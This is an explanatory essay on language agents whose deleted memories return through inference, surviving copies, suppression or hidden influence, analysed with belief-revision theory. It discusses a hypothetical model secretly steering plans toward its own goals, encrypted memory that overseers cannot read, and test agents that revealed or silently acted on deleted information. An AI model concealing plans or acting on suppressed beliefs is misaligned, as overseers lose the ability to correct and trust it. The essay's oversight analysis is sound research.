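# How deleted beliefs return in language agents: inference from context, world knowledge and fresh observation

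## Language agents and the proposal to govern them by editing their text

A language agent is a computer program that calls a large language model repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs, plans and observations as text between calls. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to continue the text it receives. On its own, the model answers one prompt and keeps no memory of it afterward. The surrounding program supplies a memory and tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a command line, which let the model work on a task for hours or days.

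Because the agent's beliefs are sentences in a file, the person responsible for the agent (the overseer) can read and change them. An overseer might want to delete a belief that is private, out of date or dangerous. Deletion here means removing the belief from the agent's text without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Deletion gives the overseer real control only if the belief stays away, and *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of agents with persistent memory, found that deleted information can come back.

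### One step of an agent

An agent might handle correspondence for a company with a plant in Lyon. A supplier writes to ask whether to deliver new office chairs to Lyon in July.

The program starts with observation, adding the email to the context alongside the agent's instructions and the recent turns of the session. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next step. The long-term memory may hold years of notes, far more than fits in a context, so in the next stage, retrieval, the program searches the memory for entries relevant to the email and copies the best matches into the context. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which set out a general scheme for such programs, gives the example of a simulated village whose characters retrieve memories by how recent, important and relevant they are.

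Now the program calls the model. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work towards an answer or action. The model then names an action, perhaps replying to the supplier or checking the plant's calendar, and the program carries it out. The result is the next observation. Last, the program writes to long-term memory. It may store the whole exchange or a sentence the model extracted from it, such as "supplier awaits a delivery date for Lyon". At the next call, the model has no record of these steps except what the program includes in its input.

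Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, compress the cycle into two equations. With $S_t$ for the long-term store at turn $t$, they read

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(u_t, W_t, R(S_t, u_t)), \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(S_t, W_t, u_t, a_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the incoming message, $W_t$ the recent turns of the session, $R$ the retrieval step, $\pi_\theta$ the model with its fixed weights $\theta$, and $a_t$ the response. An overseer who edits text can change $W_t$ or $S_t$ but not the weights, which affect every response. By the second equation, a belief that shaped $a_t$ can also affect $S_{t+1}$, so it may already have spread by the time an overseer deletes it a week later.

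### Where a belief can sit

| Place | What it holds | Can an overseer edit it as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model's working on the current step | Yes, if the overseer has access to the trace |
| Context | Everything the model reads for its next step | Yes |
| Long-term memory | Records that outlast the session | Yes, record by record |
| Summaries | Shortened versions of earlier text | Only if the program keeps them in plain language |
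| KV cache | Vectors that the model computed from the context | No, though the program can discard them and compute new ones |
| Model weights | What the model learned in training | No |

In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory designs, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction. Memory outside the model offers the best support for deletion logs and provenance (the record of where an entry came from), while memory in caches and weights offers the worst.

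Summaries fall partly on each side of that line. When a conversation grows too long for the context, the program replaces older turns with something shorter, which engineers call compaction. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a compaction item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run and is not meant for human readers. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes a fuller account from the same documentation, in which the user's messages stay word for word while a single encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. An overseer of such an agent can still delete a user's sentence about Lyon, but cannot read the encrypted item to check whether it repeats the sentence.

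A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The KV cache stores these vectors so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text at every step, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains. The cache is normally short-lived, and an overseer who edits the text and runs the model on it again gets a new cache computed only from the edited text.

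Some agents, however, store their memory as key-value pairs instead of text, such as the one described in *KEEP* (2026). In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed the rows for one exchange from the stored keys and values of Google's Gemma 3 model. The rows for later exchanges may still carry some of its influence, because the model computed them with the deleted exchange in its context. Ramesh therefore also rebuilt the memory from a conversation without that exchange and compared the two versions.

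A single belief is often stored in several of these places. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) opens with an example in which a user, Alice, asks an agent to forget a message that contains a code. Deleting the message leaves the code in an extracted fact, a summary and a profile entry, and perhaps also in the database's free pages, the search index and last night's backup. The fact, summary and profile entry are descendants of the message, meaning text or stored computation that the system produced while the message was in view.

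*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* noted in 2023 that few researchers had studied deletion in language agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on persistent agents and found that the field still focused on accumulating and retrieving information, and much less on discarding it.

### The argument for readable agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents whose beliefs and goals are stored as readable text are easier to align, which for them means easier to build with an acceptably low probability of seeking power. They speak of beliefs and desires for brevity, but their argument requires only that the agent behave as though it had them.

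Much of it compares language agents with reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding it. The reward is a formula that may not capture what the engineers wanted. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded the system for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to loop around a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly. The designer of a language agent can write "Try to win the race" and rely on the model's common sense. Reward can also teach a system to value a means for its own sake. One system that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys in a setting with plenty of keys and few chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to treat keys as a means, since the model understands what keys are for. An overseer can also read the agent's plan, although the network that wrote it remains as opaque as any other.

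They put illustrative numbers on this, starting from a 2021 estimate by Carlsmith. On the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence, Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power
- 0.4 that this grows until humanity permanently loses control
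- 0.95 that such a loss counts as an existential catastrophe

The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which gives 0.05%. Halving the first and third and reducing the second by a quarter instead gives 1.9%.

The cut to the third factor bears on deletion. The two philosophers justify it by arguing that overseers, or even simpler AI systems, can read an agent's stored plans and so "detect and disable" an agent that means to seek power. If disabling means switching the agent off, nothing has to stay deleted. This is the case in their own example, where a second model grades each plan and the program stops an agent whose plan fails. But an overseer with a useful agent will often prefer to remove the offending belief and let the agent carry on. This works only if the belief stays deleted, and it goes somewhat beyond what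 the two philosophers propose. If reading the agent's text did not reduce the third factor, their 0.05% would become 0.5% and their 1.9% about 3.7%. Failed deletions alone would raise the figures less, because overseers could still switch the agent off.

They also consider the worry that an advanced model inside the agent, "GPT-10", might develop goals of its own and, when the agent asks it to plan a Valentine's Day party, write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and does not know how its answers would affect what the agent does. They add that the model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so to pursue a plan over many calls it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, and "information stored in this way would not be secret".

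The first half of that reply is less convincing now that developers train models specifically to work as agents and describe the models' tools in the prompt. The second half holds only while overseers can read the agent's memory, and OpenAI's encrypted compaction items carry reasoning forward in a form they cannot read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could fairly answer that such a system is not a language agent in their sense, since their definition requires storage in natural language. But their probabilities also depend on a judgement that language agents in their sense will be widely used.

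A different gap matters more for deletion. The reply deals with a plan that the model has to carry from one call to the next, but a model that would reach the same plan afresh each time from the same situation doesn't need to store it. One reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper came close to this point by asking how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture, since human planning also draws on whatever the synapses encode. A language agent also draws on its weights, which hold much that isn't written in any file.

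### Four ways to delete a belief

The simplest edit is to remove a stored record. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examines what three commercial assistants let users delete. ChatGPT users can delete whole conversations or entries in the memory summaries that persist between sessions. Copilot users can delete conversations and individual saved facts, and Gemini users can also delete single prompts. Deleting one of these records does not always remove the belief. When Ohrimenko removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, the fact stayed in the chat history and appeared in a later reply.

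Redacting a document removes only part of it. The overseer strikes out one sentence of a memo and leaves the rest in the agent's files or context, because the agent still needs it.

An overseer can also filter a thought before the agent uses it. A second program reads the reasoning trace as the model writes it, removes a sentence, and has the model continue from what is left. The method relies on the model accepting the altered trace as its own. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers placed a hint at the start of the trace, and the models continued as if they had written it themselves.

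Filtering also depends on the trace influencing the action, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The experimenters gave a model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the reasoning's original decision and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action from the prompt's original decision. With about 90% of the borrowed trace included, the model's top choice followed the reasoning in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning came from matching decisions. The trace therefore had a large influence on the action, but the prompt also had some. Transplanting a chain of reasoning is a much bigger intervention than removing one sentence, though, so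 a filter may well have a weaker effect.

Finally, a user can tell the agent to forget something. Unless the agent responds by erasing records, the request only adds text, and the belief stays where it was. Xie and colleagues sort such requests into six types. Users may ask the agent to forget a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole category, or everything from a certain period, or to replace an old fact with a new one. In the sixth type, the user asks the agent to forget something that nobody ever told it but that follows from other things it has stored. These requests are awkward because there may be no record of the belief to remove.

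### The Lyon plant

Suppose that the company in the example has decided to shut its Lyon plant and has not announced it. By mistake, the decision has found its way into the agent's memory as the sentence "the Lyon plant closes on 30 June". The agent writes to staff and suppliers every day, so the overseer deletes the sentence, together with every summary and note that repeats it. Four other items remain:

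- **M**: the company redeploys the Lyon staff by 30 June.
- **L**: the lease on the plant ends on 30 June.
- **N**: the company has rented no new site.
- **P**: the company plans no Lyon output from July.

The four come from the ordinary paperwork of different departments, and nobody wrote any of them with the deleted sentence in mind. None of them mentions a closure. The agent also needs L to deal with the landlord and M to answer questions about transfers. Its next task is to answer the supplier who wants to deliver chairs in July.

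## What counts as re-deriving a deleted belief

To answer the supplier, the agent looks up what it has on Lyon. The deleted sentence is no longer in its files, but the agent concludes from the four remaining items that the plant is closing, so it has the deleted belief again. It then asks the supplier to hold the chairs.

This is re-derivation, the return of a deleted belief by inference or observation from grounds that do not come from the deleted text. It has three conditions:

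1. The agent's text contained the belief, and the overseer deleted it.
2. The agent later holds the belief again, meaning that it states the belief, would state it if asked, or reasons from it.
3. The agent got there by inference or observation, from grounds it would have had even if the deleted text had never reached it.

The third condition rules out some cases that involve inference. In one test in *AfterDeleteBench*, the memory no longer held a secret code, but separate records held its three parts, and the rule for joining them was public. Models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. This was not re-derivation, because the parts came from the code itself and agents that had never received the code never produced it.

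Observation needs the same check. If the agent opens the plant's calendar and finds no shifts after 30 June, it has re-derived the closure from a fresh source. But if it wrote to the landlord about the closure before the deletion, and the landlord's reply quotes that letter, the reply looks like fresh evidence even though the deleted sentence led to it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removes an item by rerunning the agent's history without it, but its guarantee does not cover messages the agent has already sent, or human replies that would have been different without the item.

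*Forget the Lineage* uses "re-derivation" differently, to mean a repair step that reduces how much other material a deletion removes.

### Five other failures

A deleted belief can also return, or keep having effects, in five ways that are not re-derivation. The last column of the table is about the never-exposed twin, an otherwise identical agent that never received the deleted information.

| Failure | Lyon case | Would the twin do the same? |
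|---|---|---|
| Surviving copy | A forwarded email still contains the sentence, and the agent retrieves it. | No |
| Surviving descendant | Before the deletion, the agent wrote itself a plan to find another address for Lyon deliveries after June. It rereads the plan and works out why. | No |
| Recall from the weights | A newspaper leaked the closure before the model's training ended, and the model learned it then. | Yes |
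| Suppression | The overseer only told the agent to forget the closure. The sentence is still in the context, and the agent keeps quiet until a colleague presses it. | No |
| Influence without statement | The agent still follows an old note of its own to offer Lyon suppliers three-month contracts and everyone else a year. It never mentions a closure. | No |
| Re-derivation | The agent infers the closure from the lease, the transfers, the lack of a new site and the production plan. | Yes |

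Ohrimenko gives an exact rule for finding descendants. A message from the model is tainted by an earlier message if the earlier one was in its context, or in the context of another message in its context, and so on along the chain. In one example, a user deletes the two messages that mention living in Paris, and the rule also removes two later replies from the model that still reveal the city. The rule is deliberately cautious. If the Lyon agent summarised the lease while the closure sentence was in its context, the summary counts as tainted, even if the twin would have written the same words. That caution makes sense when an overseer is deciding what to delete, but it makes the rule less useful for explaining why a belief came back, because a summary that the twin would also have written does not depend on the deleted sentence.

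Suppression and influence without statement describe how a belief shows itself, so they can overlap with the other failures. An overseer who only searches the agent's replies for the deleted words can miss both. When Yao and colleagues told agents to forget an item, the agents revealed it in every trial in answer to at least one of six probing questions, although on one set of tasks they had never revealed it in answer to the ordinary question. In another of their tests, a user withdrew a preference that had ruled out one of two similar providers. After the experimenters deleted the stored record, the agent still avoided that provider every time and never said why, while the twin agent avoided it 32% of the time.

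Comparing against the twin cannot separate re-derivation from recall, because the twin would do both. To tell them apart, the overseer can ask the model the question with an empty memory. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this check and two others in *MemCut*. They invented 456 secrets and placed each in a long conversation, where some messages stated the secret and about eight others supported it without stating it. Then they deleted the statements and everything the memory system had derived from them. Given the surviving evidence, the models still answered between 85% and 99% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the memory design. With no memory, a model answered none of them. It also answered none from the best single piece of evidence, or from the conversation with both the statements and the evidence removed, so the correct answers came from combining messages.

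These figures don't show how often re-derivation happens in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues made every secret one that a reader could infer and gave the models the relevant records instead of making them search.

An agent can also still answer some questions correctly after a deletion that worked perfectly. *Memory as a cache* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models, erasing every stored block with evidence for a target reduced accuracy from about 0.60 to 0.36. The remaining accuracy came from the passage the models were still reading and from their weights. An overseer therefore needs to know how the twin scores before treating a score above zero as a failed deletion.

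Real cases can be mixed. *LMLineage* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing an agent's sentences to their sources, attributes 72% of one sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge. If the Lyon agent infers the closure from both the lease and its old plan, percentages like these do not show which failure occurred. A more useful test is whether the belief would have returned without the plan. If so, the overseer would still face re-derivation after deleting the plan.

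### Why losing one basis need not end a belief

In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most analyses treat this link as causal. A reason may cause someone to form a belief or to keep holding it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes a dispositional account, in which, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason.

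An overseer who deletes the source of a belief relies on something like this disposition. But people often believe things for more than one reason, as the philosopher Blake-Turner notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a belief to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on the corner legs alone or on the middle leg alone. A belief with two sufficient reasons is overdetermined in the same way. It survives the loss of either reason, so a simple dispositional test would suggest that it rests on neither.

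In the Lyon example, the deleted sentence is the middle leg and the four items of paperwork are the corners. Removing the middle leg leaves the table standing. (Whether the agent needs all four items is a question about ground sets, the smallest collections of items that suffice.)

One difference is that before the deletion, the agent believed in the closure because a sentence stated it, and it may never have put the four items together. The philosopher Marshall Swain called a reason of this kind a pseudo-overdeterminant, meaning that it did not cause the belief but would have if the actual causes had been absent. Swain held that the belief rests on such unused reasons too. His critics disagree, but an overseer has cause to worry about unused reasons either way. A provenance log records what the agent used. The lease and the transfers played no part in the original belief, so the log doesn't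 connect them with it, and an overseer who follows the log will leave them in place.

Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain also bears on the definition of re-derivation. A student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period. She could equally have calculated the length from the period, so Swain's account seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, when the dependence actually runs the other way. An agent can also reason in both directions. Suppose it read that the plant was closing, inferred that there would be no Lyon output from July, and saved that conclusion. After the overseer deletes the closure, the agent could infer it again from its own note. The note might match item P word for word, but P came from the company's planners and the note came from the deleted sentence. Inferring the closure from P is re-derivation, while inferring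 it from the note relies on a surviving descendant of the deleted belief. An overseer can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

The encyclopedia gives another case in which the reasons change while the belief stays. Someone thinks that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. Later they see that this argument is invalid, but they come to think that every winner of the Nobel Prize in literature is a great poet, and Neruda won it. A language agent easily switches reasons like this, since the model works from whatever text is in its context at each call and isn't tied to the reason it used last time.

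### Two standards for a successful deletion

Researchers use two standards for deciding whether a deletion has worked. Under the twin standard, which Yao and colleagues set as the aim of forgetting, the agent must behave like an otherwise identical agent that was never exposed to the belief. Under the absence standard, the agent must not hold the belief. An agent that hasn't yet inferred the belief may do so at the next step, so in practice researchers test whether it could infer the belief from what remains. Zhang and colleagues count a deletion as successful only if no combination of the surviving messages yields the secret.

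Work on removing facts from a model's weights has a version of the absence standard called deep unlearning. If $K$ is what the model knew and $U$ is what the method removed, the removal is *deep* if the target fact does not follow from $K \setminus U$ by a given set of rules. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a removal superficial if the target is gone but still follows from what remains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the same test.

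The Lyon agent's twin never received the sentence about the closure, but it has the same lease, transfers and production plan and the same email from the supplier. If the twin also concludes that the plant is closing, the two agents send the same reply, so the deletion fully meets the twin standard but fails the absence standard.

Two of the five memory designs in *MemCut* store every message word for word and derive nothing from it. Once the experimenters remove the messages that state a secret, the store should match a store that never contained those messages. Models given the surviving evidence from those stores still recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets.

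A deletion can also meet the absence standard but fail the twin standard. If the overseer deletes all four items as well as the sentence, the agent may no longer be able to infer the closure, but unlike the twin, it can't answer the landlord's questions about the lease. An agent also fails the twin standard if it no longer holds the belief but still offers Lyon suppliers short contracts.

For privacy, the twin standard is usually the right one. A person who takes back a disclosure can reasonably ask to be no worse off for having made it, and an agent that behaves like its twin meets that request. Exact unlearning (removing data from a model as though it had never been in the training set) began as a way for users to withdraw their data, as *UnUnlearning* (2024) notes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that a request to delete training data under European privacy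 law might have nothing to do with what the model later outputs about the person. The absence standard would often require too much, because an overseer might have to delete other people's ordinary records to honour one person's request.

A good objection to this is that someone who asks an agent to forget a diagnosis probably cares much more about whether colleagues find out than about which record revealed it. *AfterDeleteBench* takes this view and counts a correct reconstruction as a disclosure even if the never-exposed agent could produce it too. (Its never-exposed agents recovered nothing in the main tests, so the two views didn't conflict there.) But this objection is about confidentiality, which an agent might owe the person even if they had never told it anything. Deleting what they said can't keep the diagnosis confidential if the agent could have worked it out anyway. The overseer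 would also have to restrict what the agent tells other people.

Governing an agent by editing its text generally requires the absence standard. The company deleted the sentence so that suppliers would not learn of the closure early. If the agent tells them anyway, it doesn't help the company that a twin that had never seen the sentence would have told them too. Similarly, if an agent reached a dangerous plan by reasoning about its situation, the twin would probably reach it too, so an overseer who made the agent match the twin would be left with an equally dangerous agent.

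Critics of unlearning have made much the same argument about models. *UnUnlearning* argues that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model does, because the knowledge can return through the context. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a phone number. Even if developers removed every trace of it from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, the model might still produce it from what it had learned about other numbers.

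An important exception is an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page the agent reads, one of the cases Yao and colleagues designed their method for. Nothing else in the agent's files is likely to lead it to that instruction, so the twin is the agent the overseer wants back. The twin standard is good enough for governing an agent whenever the overseer would be happy to run the twin.

The absence standard also depends on how well the agent reasons. A weak model might read all four Lyon items and never connect them. If the company replaced it with a stronger model, a deletion that had met the standard could fail it, even if the files hadn't changed. The twin would get the same upgrade, so the deletion could still meet the twin standard.

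### Hard cases

If the agent writes that "30 June is the last day of operations at Lyon, for good", it has restated the deleted belief in other words. It makes sense to treat two sentences as the same belief if each follows from the other given what the agent knows, since an overseer who deletes a sentence wants to remove its content. Software that compares exact text, such as the write filter in *AfterDeleteBench*, will miss the new wording.

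The same problem affects removal from weights. In an experiment in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers took a small model through six different training sequences and then trained it to stop giving an unwanted response. The targeted wording became less likely in all six cases, but an equivalent wording became less likely in only two.

An agent that reaches only a weaker conclusion has not re-derived the deleted belief. "Lyon can't take deliveries in July" follows from the closure, but a month of repairs would also explain it. An agent that concludes only this may still reveal the closure in an email to the supplier. To prevent that email, an overseer has to specify more than one belief to remove.

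The agent may also reach only a probability. Suppose it thinks that Lyon is 60% likely to close. Whether this counts depends on what the agent would do with it. If a wasted delivery costs €9,000 and a needless delay costs €1,000, then an agent that minimises expected cost holds the order whenever

$$9000\,p > 1000\,(1-p),$$

that is, whenever the probability $p$ of closure is above 0.1. For this decision, 60% has the same effect as certainty. Announcing the closure to the staff would call for much more confidence. So the overseer should set the threshold by the action they want to prevent, and treat the belief as re-derived once the agent's probability passes it.

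Tests that score only complete answers miss this kind of partial return. One condition of *AfterDeleteBench* kept two parts of each code and left out the third. No model recovered a full code, but each surviving part appeared in the replies in 69 to 104 out of every 104 cases.

Finally, the deletion itself may leave a clue. If the overseer blacks out one word of a memo, so that it reads "the Lyon plant [redacted] on 30 June", the agent can infer that someone has hidden something about Lyon. The twin has no reason to form this new belief. The agent might then guess that the missing word is "closes". Even if correct, this guess is not re-derivation, because it relies on a gap that would not exist without the deleted text. The gap works like a surviving descendant, and the overseer can remove it by rewriting the memo to show no sign of an edit. Hiding every sign may be hard in a large memory.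 *Forget the Lineage* lists as an unsolved problem how to conceal the shape of its record of what came from what.

An agent that infers the closure from a gap in the company's own paperwork has re-derived the belief, because the overseer didn't create that gap. For example, if every plant except Lyon has a production schedule for July, both the agent and the twin can learn something from the missing schedule.

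An agent that reveals a secret when asked what it has to forget is not inferring it from a gap either. In tests by Yao and colleagues, that question alone drew out the secret in at least 87% of trials, but the secret was still in the agent's context. The instruction to forget had named it, which added another copy to the context.

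## How much must be removed for a belief to stay removed

When the overseer deleted the sentence about the Lyon closure, the agent inferred the closure again from ordinary paperwork. To meet the absence standard, the overseer must delete some of the paperwork too, preferably as little as possible. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and they have an exact answer for an idealised reasoner. The overseer must delete at least one sentence from every set of sentences that is enough to infer the belief.

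### Giving up a belief in logic

$\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is the set of everything that follows logically from a set of sentences $A$. A set $K$ is logically closed if $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, meaning that it contains all its consequences. Nobody's actual beliefs are closed, because people miss most of what their beliefs imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read a closed set as the beliefs someone is committed to, whether or not they have thought of them. That reading suits an overseer, since the absence standard also covers what an agent could infer but hasn't yet.

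In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out what is still the dominant theory of belief change, which is built on closed sets. Two of them had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a legislature can similarly repeal a rule that still follows from the rules it leaves in force. In their theory, removing a belief $b$ from a closed set $K$ is called contraction and gives a set $K \div b$. Six postulates describe what a reasonable contraction does. The last one uses $K + b$, the closed set that results from adding $b$ to $K$.

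| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \div b = \mathrm{Cn}(K \div b)$ | The result is logically closed. |
| Success | If $b \notin \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $b \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \div b)$ | The belief is gone, unless it is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | $K \div b \subseteq K$ | Contraction adds nothing. |
| Vacuity | If $b \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, then $K \div b = K$ | Giving up a belief that one doesn't hold changes nothing. |
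| Extensionality | If $b \leftrightarrow d \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K \div b = K \div d$ | Equivalent sentences get the same treatment. |
| Recovery | $K \subseteq (K \div b) + b$ | Adding the belief back restores everything lost with it. |

The success condition states the absence standard formally. It exempts logical truths because they follow from any set of sentences, even an empty one. The inclusion condition forbids adding to the agent's text, which rules out instructions to forget and visible redaction marks.

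To contract a set of beliefs, one looks for the largest subsets that do not imply the belief being removed. Leaving out the belief itself is not enough. Suppose a file holds four sentences about plants in Lyon and Lille: Lyon will close; Lyon and Lille will both close; at least one of Lyon and Lille will close; Lyon will close if and only if Lille does. If an overseer deletes the first two, no remaining sentence asserts on its own that Lyon will close. But the remaining two together still imply it, because at least one plant will close and neither can close without the other. The overseer must also delete one of those two, but can keep the other.

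Each of these largest harmless subsets is called a remainder. Keeping a single remainder loses the least information but has implausible consequences, so Alchourrón and colleagues proposed partial meet contraction, which selects the best remainders and keeps only what they have in common. An operation on closed sets satisfies all six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

### The dispute over recovery

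Recovery is meant to prevent contraction from removing beliefs unnecessarily. If adding the belief back restores everything, the contraction can't have removed much that was unrelated to it. This fits some cases well. For example, someone who stops believing they have a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, seems to return to their original beliefs.

Other cases don't fit Recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader should now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

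The reason is that a closed set contains many conditionals. If $q$ is any belief in $K$, then $K$ also contains $b \to q$ ("if $b$, then $q$"), because $q$ implies it. Every remainder contains this conditional too. Suppose some remainder $X$ did not. Since $X$ is as large as it can be without implying $b$, adding $b \to q$ would make it imply $b$, so $X$ must imply $(b \to q) \to b$. That formula is logically equivalent to $b$, so $X$ would imply $b$, which no remainder does. The conditional therefore remains after the contraction, and adding $b$ back also restores $q$.

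An overseer has practical reasons to dislike this. Suppose the agent's files had also contained the claim that a fraud inquiry was the reason for the Lyon closure. To give up its belief in the closure, the agent must give up this claim too, since it implies the closure. But a contraction that satisfies Recovery leaves "if Lyon closes, a fraud inquiry is the reason". When the company announces the closure, the agent would also regain its belief in the fraud inquiry.

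Dropping Recovery while keeping closed sets has proved hard. A weaker-looking postulate, core-retainment, lets contraction remove a sentence only if that sentence helps imply the belief being given up, but on closed sets it brings Recovery back. An operation called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means giving up the other. A scholar who gives up her belief about where she parked might also have to give up her belief that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The encyclopedia's 2026 revision still lists finding a plausible contraction on closed sets without Recovery as an open problem.

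The problem largely disappears for a belief base, a set of sentences that are each held in their own right, which need not contain everything that follows from them. An agent's memory is much more like a belief base than a set closed under logical consequence. It contains the conditional about the fraud inquiry only if somebody wrote it there.

Belief bases, unlike closed sets, also show which beliefs an agent holds independently and which it derives from others. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects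 her not to. Likewise, two agents can give the same answers to every question before an edit and respond differently to the same edit, so an overseer has to check their files as well as their answers.

### Ground sets and cuts

In 1994 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed kernel contraction, which removes a belief by giving up sentences that together imply it. In the definition that Fermé, Saez and Sanz restate, a kernel is a set of sentences from the base that implies the belief, although no smaller part of the set does. An incision function selects at least one sentence from every non-empty kernel, and the reasoner gives up the selected sentences. This works because any set that still implied the belief would contain a whole kernel.

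For a language agent, the definition has to exclude background knowledge from the items that can be deleted. Hansson's reasoner could give up a general rule instead of a particular fact, but an overseer who edits text can't make the model forget that a factory needs workers. A ground set is then a minimal collection of retained items that, together with background knowledge, implies the belief. A cut is a set of deletions that includes at least one item from every ground set.

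The Lyon agent's four items cover the staff transfers (M), the end of the lease (L), the lack of a new site (N) and the lack of planned output (P). We will treat the following inferences as certain for now.

| Ground set | Background knowledge that completes the inference |
|---|---|
| {M, P} | A plant with no staff and no planned output is closing. |
| {L, N} | A plant that loses its building and has nowhere to move is closing. |
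| {P, N} | A plant that stops production, with no new site where it could resume, is closing. |

The other pairs could have an innocent explanation. For example, if the agent had only M and L, it might suppose that the plant and its staff are moving to a new building.

No single deletion is enough. Without P, the agent can still use the lease and the lack of a new site. Without N, it can use the transfers and the production plan, and without M or L it can use P and N. There are six ways to delete two items, and only three of them work:

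- {P, N}, which leaves the agent with M and L
- {P, L}, which leaves M and N
- {M, N}, which leaves L and P

Deleting M and P together fails, even though they form a complete ground set, because the agent can still infer the belief from {L, N}. An overseer who finds one chain of reasoning and removes all of it loses two items without preventing the belief from returning.

### What a cut costs

The agent needs M and L for its dealings with staff and the landlord. It might also use P to tell customers which plant will fill their orders, and N to answer property agents who offer the company new premises. Deleting P and N is the only option that leaves the agent's beliefs about both the transfers and the lease intact, but the agent may then promise a customer goods from Lyon in August.

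Which cut is best depends on how much the agent uses each item. If 30 emails a month depend on M, 12 on P, 4 on L and 1 on N, and no email depends on more than one, removing {P, N} affects 13 emails, {P, L} 16 and {M, N} 31. If customers ask about Lyon's production 40 times a month instead of 12, removing {M, N} affects the fewest emails, but the agent can then no longer answer questions about transfers. Belief-revision theorists make the same kind of choice using a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which a reasoner first gives up the beliefs that are least useful in inquiry. They usually recommend keeping general laws over single facts, which an overseer has to do anyway because the general laws are in the agent's weights.

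Removing the belief that the plant is closing may not stop the email that worried the company. An agent that knows only M and L can't conclude that the plant is closing, but it can still infer that nobody will be at the old address in July to receive chairs. To stop it from telling the supplier this, the overseer must also remove the weaker belief that Lyon can't take deliveries in July. L and M each imply that belief on their own, and P and N together imply it because they imply the closure. The ground sets are now {L}, {M} and {P, N}, so the overseer must delete three of the four items, including L and M, the two that the agent most needed.

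This pattern is general. If the closure implies a weaker belief, every cut that removes the weaker belief also removes the closure, but a cut that removes the closure may leave the weaker belief in place. Removing the weaker belief therefore takes a cut at least as large as the smallest one that removes the closure.

With four items, an overseer can check all 16 possible deletions by hand. With 300 items there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Finding the fewest items to delete so that every ground set loses at least one is the hitting set problem. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A quick method that may delete more than necessary is to pick any intact ground set, delete all of it, and repeat until no ground set is intact. If no ground set has more than $k$ items, this deletes at most $k$ times as many items as necessary.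 At Lyon it could delete all four items, first M and P, then L and N.

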